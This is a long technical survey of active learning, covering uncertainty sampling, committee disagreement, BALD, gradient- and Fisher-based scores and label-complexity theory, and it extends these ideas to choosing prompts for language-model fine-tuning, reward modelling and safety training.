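# Active learning and the selection of hard examples for model training, from classifiers to language model safety

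## The basic idea of choosing which examples to learn from

Active learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a model's current state to choose which examples it trains on next. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labelled examples than random selection would need. It matters most where raw data is plentiful but labelling takes a lot of work. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), which gave the field its standard framework, reports that a trained linguist can take ten minutes to transcribe one minute of speech word by word, and nearly seven hours to mark its individual sounds. Researchers first applied active learning to classifiers, which sort items such as emails, images or news stories into categories. More recently they have applied it to language models, where they choose prompts, and in safety training they often choose the prompts on which the model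 behaves worst.

Active learning modifies ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answer, or label. An example might be an email, labelled "spam" or "not spam". The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the correct label received a low probability. The examples that already have labels make up the labelled set. There is usually also a much larger collection of unlabelled examples, called the pool. The source of a missing label is called the oracle. In the early literature the oracle was nearly always a human annotator, but it can also be a laboratory experiment, an answer key or another model.

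### The active learning loop

In passive training, somebody draws examples from the pool at random, gets labels for them and trains the model. Active learning replaces the random draw with a cycle:

1. Train a first model on a small labelled set.
2. Run that model on the examples in the pool and give each one a score. The rule that produces the scores and picks from them is the query strategy.
3. Send the top-scoring example, or a small batch of them, to the oracle. This request is a query.
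4. Move the newly labelled examples from the pool into the labelled set.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged set and go back to step 2, until the labelling budget runs out.

The scores change when the model changes at step 5, so an example that ranked high in one round may rank low in the next. The simplest query strategy, and the most common when Settles wrote, is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples whose labels the model is least sure of. When there are two possible labels, these are the examples for which the model gives each label a probability close to one half.

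The name comes from Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, whose experiment shows the loop at work. Their pool held 319,463 headlines from the Associated Press newswire, and the task was to recognise stories belonging to one of ten rare categories, such as savings bonds or the Nielsen television ratings. Rarity is what makes random labelling wasteful here. If one headline in a thousand belongs to a category, then a random sample of 500 will usually contain no member of it at all, and a classifier can't learn a category from that. Lewis and Gale started each run with three known members, trained a classifier, and then went through 249 rounds in which the program selected four headlines near the probability of one half, looked up their labels and retrained. (The oracle was simulated, as it is in most such experiments: the labels existed already, and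 the program simply didn't see them until it asked.)

After 999 labels, most of these classifiers did as well as ones trained on 100,000 or more random headlines, and in some cases they needed 500 times fewer labels. But on six of the ten categories, the classifier with 999 chosen labels beat the one trained on the entire pool, and Lewis and Gale concluded that their training method made poor use of large datasets. The 500-fold difference therefore partly reflects how poorly the method used the large random samples.

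They also tested a second selection rule, which picked the headlines most likely to belong to the category. It did much worse. On stories about Burma, it scored 0.201, compared with 0.653 for uncertainty sampling, on a scale where 1 means the classifier found every relevant story and nothing else. Choosing examples therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, and a lot depends on the selection rule.

Active learning experiments all compare a selection strategy with a random baseline, which uses the same amount of data drawn at random from the same pool. Without this baseline, an improvement after training shows only that more data helped. Researchers usually plot accuracy against the number of labels for each method, and consider a strategy better if its curve is above the random one for most or all of its length.

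### The 2009 survey and its forerunners

Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* began as a chapter of a 2008 doctoral thesis, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison issued it as Computer Sciences Technical Report 1648 in January 2009. The 2010 edition added a part on practical matters, including oracles that give wrong labels and when to stop. The subject was about two decades old by then, and the survey was useful in large part because it grouped scattered work under common headings.

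Active learning can be divided into three settings according to where the candidate examples come from. In the first, the learning program invents its own examples and asks the oracle about them. Angluin (1988) studied this mathematically in *Queries and Concept Learning*. In the paper's poker illustration, the program learns which hands beat which by asking the oracle whether one specific hand beats another. Invented examples can be hard for people to label. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters this way, many of the images it generated were hybrids that no person could read. The method works better when the oracle is an experiment, as with a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own tests on yeast. In the second setting, real examples arrive in a stream, and the program decides whether to ask for a label for each one. This is the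 selective sampling that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) described in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. The third setting is the pool of Lewis and Gale, where the program can rank a whole collection before it asks about anything. *Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty* (2025), which deals with choosing prompts, still uses the same three categories. The pool matters most for what follows, since researchers working on language models typically start from a large file of prompts.

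The survey opens its case with two demonstrations of uncertainty sampling on a pool. For the first, Settles generated 400 points on a plane, 200 from each of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model was logistic regression, which here draws a straight line between the two classes. It reached an accuracy of 0.7 on the remaining points when trained on 30 randomly chosen labels, and 0.9 when trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. Settles's explanation is that most of the random points lay far from the border between the clouds and so did little to determine where the line should go, whereas the points chosen by uncertainty sampling lay close to it.

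This is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. The centres of the clouds are four standard deviations apart, so a vertical line halfway between them would classify about 98% of points correctly, and logistic regression on 30 random points would normally produce a boundary close to that line. The accuracy of 0.7 seems to come from an unusually bad random sample. The 2009 edition described the result as a 67% reduction in error, but the 2010 edition dropped that sentence.

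The second demonstration uses 2,000 real posts from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, half about baseball and half about hockey. The model was again logistic regression, and Settles averaged the results over ten splits of the data. After 30 labels, accuracy was 0.730 with random sampling and 0.810 with uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling therefore cut the error rate by a little under a third, from 27% to 19%. It remained more accurate at every point up to 100 labels. The size of this effect is more believable than in the toy example, but it comes from one easy task, and on some other tasks active selection does no better than random selection or even does worse.

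### Informative, uncertain and hard

People often summarise active learning as training on the hardest examples. That runs together three properties which an example can have separately.

An example is informative if training on it would improve the model a lot. The goal is to find such examples, but nobody can observe the improvement in advance, so every query strategy ranks the pool by some substitute. Settles uses "informative" in this general sense, for whatever a strategy is meant to estimate. One substitute is uncertainty. An example is uncertain if the model's probabilities are spread over several labels, which a program can compute without knowing the correct one. An example is hard if the current model gets it wrong, and to know that, you need the label or some other way of checking the answer. The survey's strategies rank examples by how informative or uncertain they are, and "hard"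 is a later shorthand.

Uncertain examples are tempting to call hard because a model with accurate probabilities is most likely to get them wrong. In two-way classification, such a model will be wrong on about half the examples it scores at 0.5, but on only one in fifty of those it scores at 0.98. Lewis and Gale noted that uncertainty sampling resembles an older technique of training on misclassified examples, except that when data has no labels "we must use the classifier itself to guess" which ones those are.

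Uncertainty sampling can miss informative examples when a model's probabilities are inaccurate. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Suppose it gives "dog" a probability of 0.02. The usual measure of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the white dog has a loss of about 3.9. A blurry picture on which the classifier is split evenly has a loss of about 0.7, whichever animal it shows. Ranking by loss puts the white dog first, while uncertainty sampling picks the blurry picture and leaves the white dog near the bottom of the list. Yet the white dog is probably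 more informative, because its label would expose a mistake that the classifier makes on a whole group of images.

Cohn and colleagues had shown the same failure in a small neural network two decades earlier. The network had to learn a target made up of two separate regions of a plane, but the first random sample contained no points from the region on the right. They treated outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain and requested labels only for points in that range. Standard training produces sharp boundaries even where there is no data, so the network confidently classified the right-hand region as outside the target, and after ten rounds the method had still queried no points there. To fix this, they looked for disagreement among networks that all fit the labelled data, instead of relying on the outputs of a single network.

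Lakkaraju and colleagues call such confident errors "unknown unknowns" and say that active learning cannot be used to find them. That seems right for uncertainty sampling but too strong for active learning in general, since their own method also makes a limited number of oracle queries and uses each answer to choose the next query. It groups examples by their features and the model's confidence, then queries more often from the groups where it has found mistakes. Unlike uncertainty sampling, it does not assume that the model's uncertainty shows where its errors are.

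An example can also be uncertain or hard without being informative. If its label is effectively random, the model should be unsure of it, and more labels will not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) bases its query strategy on the conjecture that an example's usefulness depends more on uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge than on uncertainty from randomness in the data. The most obvious case of a hard but uninformative example is one with a wrong label. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) mapped four datasets by how a model's predictions changed during training and found that the examples the model never learned were often mislabelled.

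Even so, some papers blur these terms. *A Simple Non-i.i.d. Sampling Approach for Efficient Training and Better Generalization* (2018) uses the training loss "as an indicator of the uncertainty of an example", but the two can differ, as they do for the white dog, which has high loss and low uncertainty. *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) first describes active learning as querying the most informative examples, and a few sentences later as focusing on the hardest cases, where difficult examples are the most valuable ones. Whether difficult examples are the most valuable has to be settled by experiment in each setting.

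### Terms for language models

A language model takes a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and writes an answer. The writing normally involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. The share of a prompt's rollouts that are correct is its success rate, and the hardest prompts are the ones with the lowest rates. This gives difficulty a natural scale that it lacks for a classifier with one fixed prediction per example. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measure the success rate by sampling five rollouts for each problem in a set of school mathematics questions and comparing the final numbers with an answer key.

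Most language models first go through a long phase of training on general text, and prompt selection applies to the shorter phases that follow. These phases can use several training methods, which require different information from the oracle. Fine-tuning on example answers is the closest to ordinary supervised training. Each prompt comes with a complete answer, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Training from comparisons requires only a preference. People compare alternative answers and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

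A third way is to train directly from rewards, which requires a way to check the result but no example answers or human preferences. Pikus and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in their experiments. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, called rollouts, gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and subtracts the group's average reward. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

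Safety training uses the same methods but defines a mistake differently. It mostly concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by framing the request as a role-play or a hypothetical. Harm has no answer key, so researchers use a judge, a model that labels another model's answers as harmful, harmless or a refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sample 64 rollouts for each prompt and label each one by majority vote of three judges. They measure a prompt's hardness by its harmful rate, the share of its rollouts judged harmful, so a prompt that gets 16 harmful answers out of 64 has a harmful rate of 0.25.

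The harmful rate describes a single prompt. To describe a whole model, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so Gupta and colleagues also measure overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Their test for this includes requests that are worded like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous.

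The 1994 loop repeated, but both of these language model experiments run it only once. They compute difficulty scores from the original model's rollouts before training and don't update them as the model improves. The purpose of selection can also differ. Lewis and Gale wanted to save human annotators work, and Pikus and colleagues still have an annotation budget in mind. Gupta and colleagues get their labels from judge models and their example answers from the model's own safe rollouts, so selection saves no human labelling. Its value depends on whether training on the harder prompts makes the model safer than training on the same number of random ones.

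## How a learner scores an example

Some query strategies score how unsure the current model is about an example's label, or how much several models disagree about it. Others estimate how much training on the example would change the model or reduce its errors. These estimates are closer to what makes an example informative, but they take far more computation.

### Uncertainty in a single model

A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probability $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ to label $y$ for an example $x$. The three common versions of uncertainty sampling need only these probabilities.

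Least confidence uses the most probable label, $\hat y$, and picks the example with the highest value of

$$1 - P_\theta(\hat y \mid x).$$

The least-confidence score of an example is one minus the probability the model gives its most likely label. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this is the chance that its best guess is wrong. The score ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels.

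Margin sampling uses the two most probable labels, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, and picks the example with the smallest gap between them:

$$P_\theta(\hat y_1 \mid x) - P_\theta(\hat y_2 \mid x).$$

The original January 2009 edition of Settles's survey covers only least confidence and entropy. The margin formula appears in the 2010 edition, but Settles and Craven had already given it in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2008), where they credit the method to a 2001 paper by Scheffer, Decomain and Wrobel.

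Entropy takes all the labels into account. The strategy picks the example with the highest value of

$$H = -\sum_i P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\,\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The term $-\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the loss on the example if $y_i$ is the correct label. Entropy is therefore the expected loss under the model's own label probabilities. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. For three labels, its maximum is 1.10 nats, when each label has a probability of one third.

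The three scores can disagree. Suppose a pool holds three items, each with three possible labels:

| Item | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Margin sampling picks A, where two labels are almost tied and the third is very unlikely. Least confidence and entropy both pick B, where the most likely label has a probability of only 0.40 and the entropy is close to its maximum. None of them picks C. Least confidence and entropy can also disagree. Given one item with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 and another with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, least confidence picks the first, while entropy picks the second (1.00 nats against 0.69), where all three labels are still possible. Entropy is a better choice when the model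 needs good probabilities for every label, and margin is better when it only has to get the top label right.

With two labels, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank the pool in the same order. Let $p$ be the larger of the two probabilities. Least confidence is then $1-p$, the margin is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$, and the entropy is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, least confidence and entropy fall and the margin widens, so the examples nearest 0.5 come first under all three. Lewis and Gale used this rule on news headlines.

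Text is harder to score because one example may need many labels. Settles and Craven studied tasks in which a model labels every word of a sentence, for instance as part of a person's name or an organisation's. They measured the model's uncertainty about a sentence by averaging the entropy over its words, by adding it up, or by computing the entropy of the whole sequence of labels. On a collection of newswire articles, they compared the area under each method's learning curve, where 150 is the maximum. Random selection scored 78.8, the summed entropy 89.7 and the whole-sequence entropy 90.1. The average entropy per word, which corrects for sentence length, scored only 38.9, much worse than random selection. In their logs, they found that scores divided by length sometimes favoured short sentences with few or no names.

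### Disagreement within a committee

A single model can be confident and wrong, as Cohn and colleagues' network was. Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, scores an example by how much several models trained on the same labelled set disagree about it.

Many models usually fit the existing labels equally well, and researchers call the set of all such models the version space. If two of them predict different labels for a new example, its true label must count against at least one of them. If they all predict the same label, the true label will rule out none of them, unless they are all wrong. Querying examples on which the models disagree therefore shrinks the version space quickly. Nobody can list the whole version space of a realistic model, so a committee serves as a small sample from it.

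The committee can be very small. Settles notes that two or three members have worked well in practice, and Settles and Craven used three, each trained on a different random resample of the labelled set. For neural networks, Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, describe a substitute based on dropout that needs less computation. One network makes several predictions for the same example, each with a different random subset of its units switched off, and these predictions serve as the committee.

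There are two standard measures of disagreement. For vote entropy, each of the $C$ members casts one vote for its most probable label. If $V(y_i)$ is the number of votes for label $y_i$, the score is

$$-\sum_i \frac{V(y_i)}{C}\log\frac{V(y_i)}{C}.$$

The alternative uses the members' full probabilities. It first averages them into a consensus, $P_C$, and then measures how far each member $P_c$ lies from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

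$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_i P_c(y_i \mid x)\log\frac{P_c(y_i \mid x)}{P_C(y_i \mid x)}.$$

Suppose two members give a label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. They vote for different labels, so the vote entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. Two members at 0.99 and 0.01 also score 1 bit. The KL score is about 0.0003 bits for the first pair, who nearly agree, and 0.92 bits for the second, who disagree sharply. In Settles and Craven's experiments, however, summed vote entropy scored higher than summed KL divergence, averaging 89.6 against 86.5 over eight text collections.

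### Ignorance and noise

A model may assign a probability of 0.5 because it has seen too few examples of that kind. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and a label would help reduce it. The model may also assign 0.5 because labels vary at random among examples it cannot tell apart, as with the toss of a fair coin. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and further labels will leave the probability at 0.5. Ordinary uncertainty sampling does not distinguish between the two, so it can use its labeling budget on examples whose labels are random.

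Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only given the information the model receives. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, therefore suggests that collecting more labels is more promising when epistemic uncertainty dominates, but that measuring more about each example may be better when aleatoric uncertainty dominates. For example, a blurred photograph may stay ambiguous however many blurred photographs people label, while a sharper camera could resolve the ambiguity.

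The best-known score for the epistemic part comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They work with a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameter settings that remain plausible given the labelled data $\mathcal D$. The best query is the one whose answer should narrow this distribution most:

$$H[\theta \mid \mathcal D] - \mathbb E_{y}\bigl[H[\theta \mid y, x, \mathcal D]\bigr].$$

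Computing this directly is slow. A program would have to update the posterior for every candidate and every possible label, and measure the entropy of a distribution over what may be an enormous number of parameters. But the expression equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric. The amount that the label reveals about the parameters is the amount that the parameters reveal about the label. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore rewrite it as

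$$H[y \mid x, \mathcal D] - \mathbb E_{\theta}\bigl[H[y \mid x, \theta]\bigr].$$

Now all the entropies are over labels, and the learner can use the same posterior for every candidate. The left-hand term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, or the total uncertainty. The right-hand term is the average entropy of the predictions from individual parameter settings, the uncertainty that would remain even if the right parameters were known. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that more labels could remove. The score is high when each setting gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, hence the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

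In a committee of two, if both members give a label a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one member gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and its entropy still 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the score is about 0.92. Uncertainty sampling on the averaged prediction would rank these two examples equally.

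The 0.92 also matches the KL score of the same committee, because the two formulas are equivalent. Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula into two terms gives the entropy of the consensus minus the average entropy of the members. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a paper comparing measures of uncertainty, writes mutual information in the KL form. The committee score that McCallum and Nigam proposed in 1998 is therefore BALD with a handful of models in place of the full posterior.

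Houlsby and colleagues tested the score with Gaussian process classifiers, which keep a distribution over functions. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, plain entropy and committees with one vote per member both performed poorly because neither accounts for label noise. On many of the real datasets, though, entropy did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Without noise, the right-hand term disappears and the two scores are the same, so BALD's gain over entropy depends on how noisy the labels are.

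In larger networks the separation is less clean. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small committee restricts which combinations of the two parts can occur. Suppose one of two members is certain of a label and the other gives it a probability of 0.9. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which the formula attributes 0.23 to noise and only 0.05 to disagreement. With two members and two labels, no other pair of predictions with the same total could score higher on disagreement. So when predictions are confident, the formula attributes most of the uncertainty to noise, whatever its real source. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and in the paper's image classifiers the share attributed to disagreement fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Adding members to the committee raised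 that share.

Heavy noise also seems to make the score less reliable, even though the score is meant to filter noise out. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators drop to near-random performance when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to mutual information, citing its success in active learning, but acknowledges that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often can't be separated cleanly.

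### Estimating the effect of training

Uncertainty and disagreement are properties of predictions. Three other strategies estimate how training on the example would change the model.

Expected gradient length estimates the size of the change. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter. Training adjusts the parameters in proportion to it, so a long gradient means a large update. The correct label is still unknown, so the strategy averages over all of them:

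$$\sum_i P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\,\bigl\lVert \nabla \ell_\theta(x, y_i) \bigr\rVert.$$

The learner can compute the gradient on the new example alone. Strictly, the gradient should cover the whole labelled set with that example added, but when the model has just finished training, the gradient over the old examples is near zero.

In two-class logistic regression, if the model gives one label a probability of $p$, the expected gradient length is $2p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the example's list of feature values. This is an uncertainty score multiplied by the size of the input, so careless scaling of the features can decide which examples are chosen. For instance, an example with $p=0.9$ and $\lVert x\rVert=3$ scores 0.54, while one with $p=0.5$ and $\lVert x\rVert=1$ scores 0.50. Like uncertainty sampling, this method also gives low scores to confident mistakes.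 The white dog that a classifier labels "cat" with 98% confidence would cause a large update if its true label were revealed, but the "dog" label has a weight of only 0.02 in the average. The picture therefore scores about a thirteenth as much as an evenly split one with features of the same size.

A large update isn't necessarily an improvement. Expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum introduced in 2001, aims at the improvement itself. For each candidate $x$ and each possible label $y_i$, the program adds the pair to the labelled set, retrains the model to get new parameters $\theta^{+}$, and estimates the new model's errors on the other examples $x_u$ in the pool. It picks the candidate with the lowest value of

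$$\sum_i P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\sum_u \bigl(1 - P_{\theta^{+}}(\hat y \mid x_u)\bigr).$$

The pool has no labels, so the "error" in this formula is only the retrained model's own estimate. A label that makes the model overconfident would therefore appear to reduce the error. Another version replaces the inner term with the entropy of each prediction, which corresponds to expected loss.

The choice between the two versions affects how well the method works. In *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022) found that the version counting errors did no better than random selection, or fell well short of the best methods, on four of their seven image datasets. A label that raises the model's confidence on thousands of images without changing any prediction leaves the error count unchanged, so it receives no value under that version. Such labels do prevent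 errors over several rounds, and the entropy version counts the gain in confidence.

Mussmann and colleagues also show how this strategy relates to BALD. The information a label carries about the parameters has one part that helps predict some other example and one part that is irrelevant to it. BALD counts both parts, while their entropy version counts only the useful one, summed over a set of unlabelled validation images. The entropy version beat BALD in four of 14 experiments and tied in the other ten. The gap was widest when the starting data differed from the data used to judge the model, which is when information about the parameters is most likely to be irrelevant to the predictions being judged.

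Variance reduction comes from the statistics of experimental design, and the reasoning is clearest for models that predict a number. The expected squared error of such a model is a sum of three terms: the noise in the true values, the squared bias (error because the type of model cannot represent the truth), and the variance, which is how much the prediction would differ if the model had been trained on another sample. Choosing examples well can't remove the noise or the bias, so the strategy goes after the variance. For a neural network, the variance of the output at $x$ is approximately

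$$\sigma^2(x) \approx g^{\top} F^{-1} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how tightly the labelled data pin down the parameters, and its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of their estimates. The strategy works out how $F$ would change with each candidate added and picks the one that leaves the lowest average variance.

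The counterpart for classifiers is the Fisher information ratio. The learner picks the candidate that minimises $\mathrm{tr}\bigl(I_x^{-1} I_U\bigr)$, where $I_x$ is the Fisher information of the candidate, $I_U$ is that of the whole pool, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The ratio is low when a candidate is informative about the parameters that matter across the pool. Outliers therefore tend to score badly, whereas the simpler scores need an added density weight to avoid outliers.

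### Cost on large models

The strategies differ greatly in how much computation they need. In the table, $K$ is the number of model parameters and $C$ is the size of the committee.

| Strategy | Work needed to score the pool |
|---|---|
| Least confidence, margin, entropy | One prediction per candidate |
| Query by committee, BALD | $C$ trained models, or $C$ dropout runs of one model, and $C$ predictions per candidate |
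| Expected gradient length | One gradient of $K$ numbers per candidate and label |
| Expected error reduction | One retraining per candidate and label, each followed by predictions on the rest of the pool |
| Variance reduction | Inversion of a $K \times K$ matrix per candidate, with work growing as $K^3$ |

Settles and Craven timed most of these on 2008 hardware. Uncertainty sampling scored tens of thousands of sentences in under a minute. Committees took three or four minutes per batch of queries, and expected gradient length and the Fisher information ratio took eight to ten, rising above half an hour on the larger collections. The extra time did not improve results on average. Least confidence scored 91.6 over the eight collections, and the two slowest methods scored 90.0 each. Settles and Craven concluded that expected gradient length was "likely not worth its additional computational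 expense". They were more cautious about Fisher information, which did best on some collections but barely matched random selection on others, perhaps because of the shortcuts they needed to compute it.

Their models had at most a few hundred thousand input features. For a language model with seven billion parameters, one gradient stored at two bytes per number fills 14 gigabytes, and a full Fisher matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. With a pool of 10,000 examples and ten possible labels, expected error reduction would require retraining the model 100,000 times to choose one query. When the label is a free-text answer, even summing over the possible labels is infeasible. Settles and Craven faced a mild form of this problem because the number of ways to label a sentence grows exponentially with its length, so they summed over only the 15 most probable labellings.

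Approximations make some of these methods practical. Mussmann and colleagues avoid retraining by running one network many times with dropout and checking how its predictions for a candidate vary together with its predictions for the validation images. If the runs that label the candidate "cat" also label a certain validation image "cat", learning the candidate's label would help determine that image's label. The computation still grows with the square of the number of classes, so their wildlife dataset, with 182 classes, needs about 330 times as much as a ten-class dataset with the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant of expected gradient length that computes gradients only for the word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words.

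The oldest shortcut for Fisher information is to keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which reduces $K^2$ numbers to $K$. Settles and Craven did this in 2008, and *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) does it to compare the layers of a language model and choose which to train, not to select examples. A diagonal matrix treats each parameter separately, so it loses any information about how they interact. *SPICE* (2026), which selects instruction data for language models, scores a whole set of examples by the logarithm of a determinant built from their gradients. For large models, it uses an approximation whose computational requirements grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of parameters.

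Another shortcut is to apply the classical method to the last layer only. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, did this for the reward models used in RLHF. They treat the network up to its last layer as fixed, so that what remains is a logistic regression on the difference $d$ between the features of the two answers in a comparison. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first answer, the Fisher information of a set of pairs is

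$$\sum d\,d^{\top}\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model gives the two answers equal chances of being preferred. Shen and colleagues compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The factor $d\,d^{\top}$ gives the direction in which the two answers differ. Their rule, D-optimality, picks the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the sum, which is large only if the pairs differ in many directions. Ten copies of one uncertain comparison would therefore score badly, although each has maximum entropy. If the posterior is Gaussian, a D-optimal choice that takes account of earlier labels also narrows the posterior as much as possible, which links the rule to BALD, because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the determinant of its covariance matrix.

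Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring methods on two datasets of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, using features from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Each method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling in each round. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimality ranked new answers more accurately than those trained on the same number of pairs chosen by entropy or a batch version of BALD, and their results varied less from run to run. Retraining took only minutes because the reward model was a small network on top of features that the language model had already computed. The labels came from existing reward models instead of human annotators, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people label inconsistently. And if the features don't capture what makes an answer harmful, the last layer's Fisher information can't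 identify the comparisons that would help the reward model learn it.

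## When choosing beats random sampling, and when it fails

### The best case

Active learning saves the most labels when the task is to find a threshold on a line, a toy problem that Settles uses to show its potential. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 points in order. The first 600 have the label 0 and the rest have the label 1, but the labels are hidden at the start. The program queries point 500 and gets a 0, so the change must come later. It then queries point 750 and gets a 1, so the change lies between 500 and 750. Each further label halves the remaining range. Ten labels are enough to locate the change, and the program can then fill in the other 990.

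Ten random labels would typically leave about 180 points in doubt, between the last known 0 and the first known 1. Halving that stretch takes twice as many labels with random selection, but only one more with binary search. The number of labels needed to keep the error rate below ε therefore grows as 1/ε for random selection and as log(1/ε) for binary search. Lowering ε from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the labels needed for random selection by 1,000, but adds only about ten for binary search. Binary search reduces only the number of labels, since both methods need equally many unlabelled points. Uncertainty sampling carries out the same search if the model places its boundary in the middle of the stretch in doubt, since the middle point is then the least certain.

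The calculation assumes that the labels contain no noise. If the oracle wrongly answers 1 for point 500, binary search moves to the first half, gets only 0s and puts the change at 500, so it mislabels about 100 points. The calculation also assumes that the model class is correct, meaning that some threshold separates the labels. If points 1 to 200 also had the label 1, binary search would never query any of them. It would mislabel all 200, and its queries would not reveal the error. Ten random labels would include at least one of those points about 89% of the time.

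The problem also has only one dimension. If the 1,000 points lie on a circle instead and the classifier is a straight line, the line can separate any single point from all the others. When exactly one point has the label 1, each query that returns a 0 rules out only the point queried, so the program has to try points one at a time and needs about 500 labels on average. Settles reports that Dasgupta proved the general result in 2004: in the worst case, linear classifiers need on the order of 1/ε labels, which is no better than random selection.

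Balcan and colleagues showed in 2008 that active learning nevertheless always needs fewer labels than random sampling once the target error is small enough. The two results are compatible. Suppose the line cuts off an arc that holds 1% of a very large pool. Finding a first member of the arc takes about 100 labels, but the program can then locate both ends by binary search. Those first 100 or so labels don't depend on the target error, so they matter less as the target error falls. Lewis and Gale avoided this initial search by starting each run with three known members of the rare category.

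Freund and colleagues also proved a logarithmic result in 1997 for query by committee, a method people use in practice. Under certain assumptions, it needs about d/ε unlabelled examples but requests labels for only about d log(1/ε) of them, where d measures how flexible the model class is. Their proof still required perfect labels and a correct model class.

### What noise does to the savings

Later theory allowed for noisy labels, mostly by studying disagreement-based algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps every classifier still plausible given the labels so far, and requests labels only for examples on which at least two of them disagree. The number of labels it needs depends on how quickly the set of such examples shrinks.

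The usual measure of this is the disagreement coefficient, which *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) describes as perhaps the most studied complexity measure in the field. Let $B(r)$ be the set of classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of the data, and let $\mathrm{DIS}(B(r))$ be the set of examples on which at least two members of $B(r)$ disagree. The coefficient is the largest value of the ratio

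$$\theta = \sup_{r>r_0}\frac{P\bigl(\mathrm{DIS}(B(r))\bigr)}{r},$$

where $r_0$ is a small cut-off. For thresholds on a line, the classifiers in $B(r)$ have thresholds up to $r$ to the left or right of the best one, so they disagree on a share $2r$ of the data and θ is 2. On the circle, two classifiers that each pick out a single point differ on only two points in 1,000, but all such classifiers together disagree about the whole circle. The coefficient there is 1 divided by 0.002, or 500.

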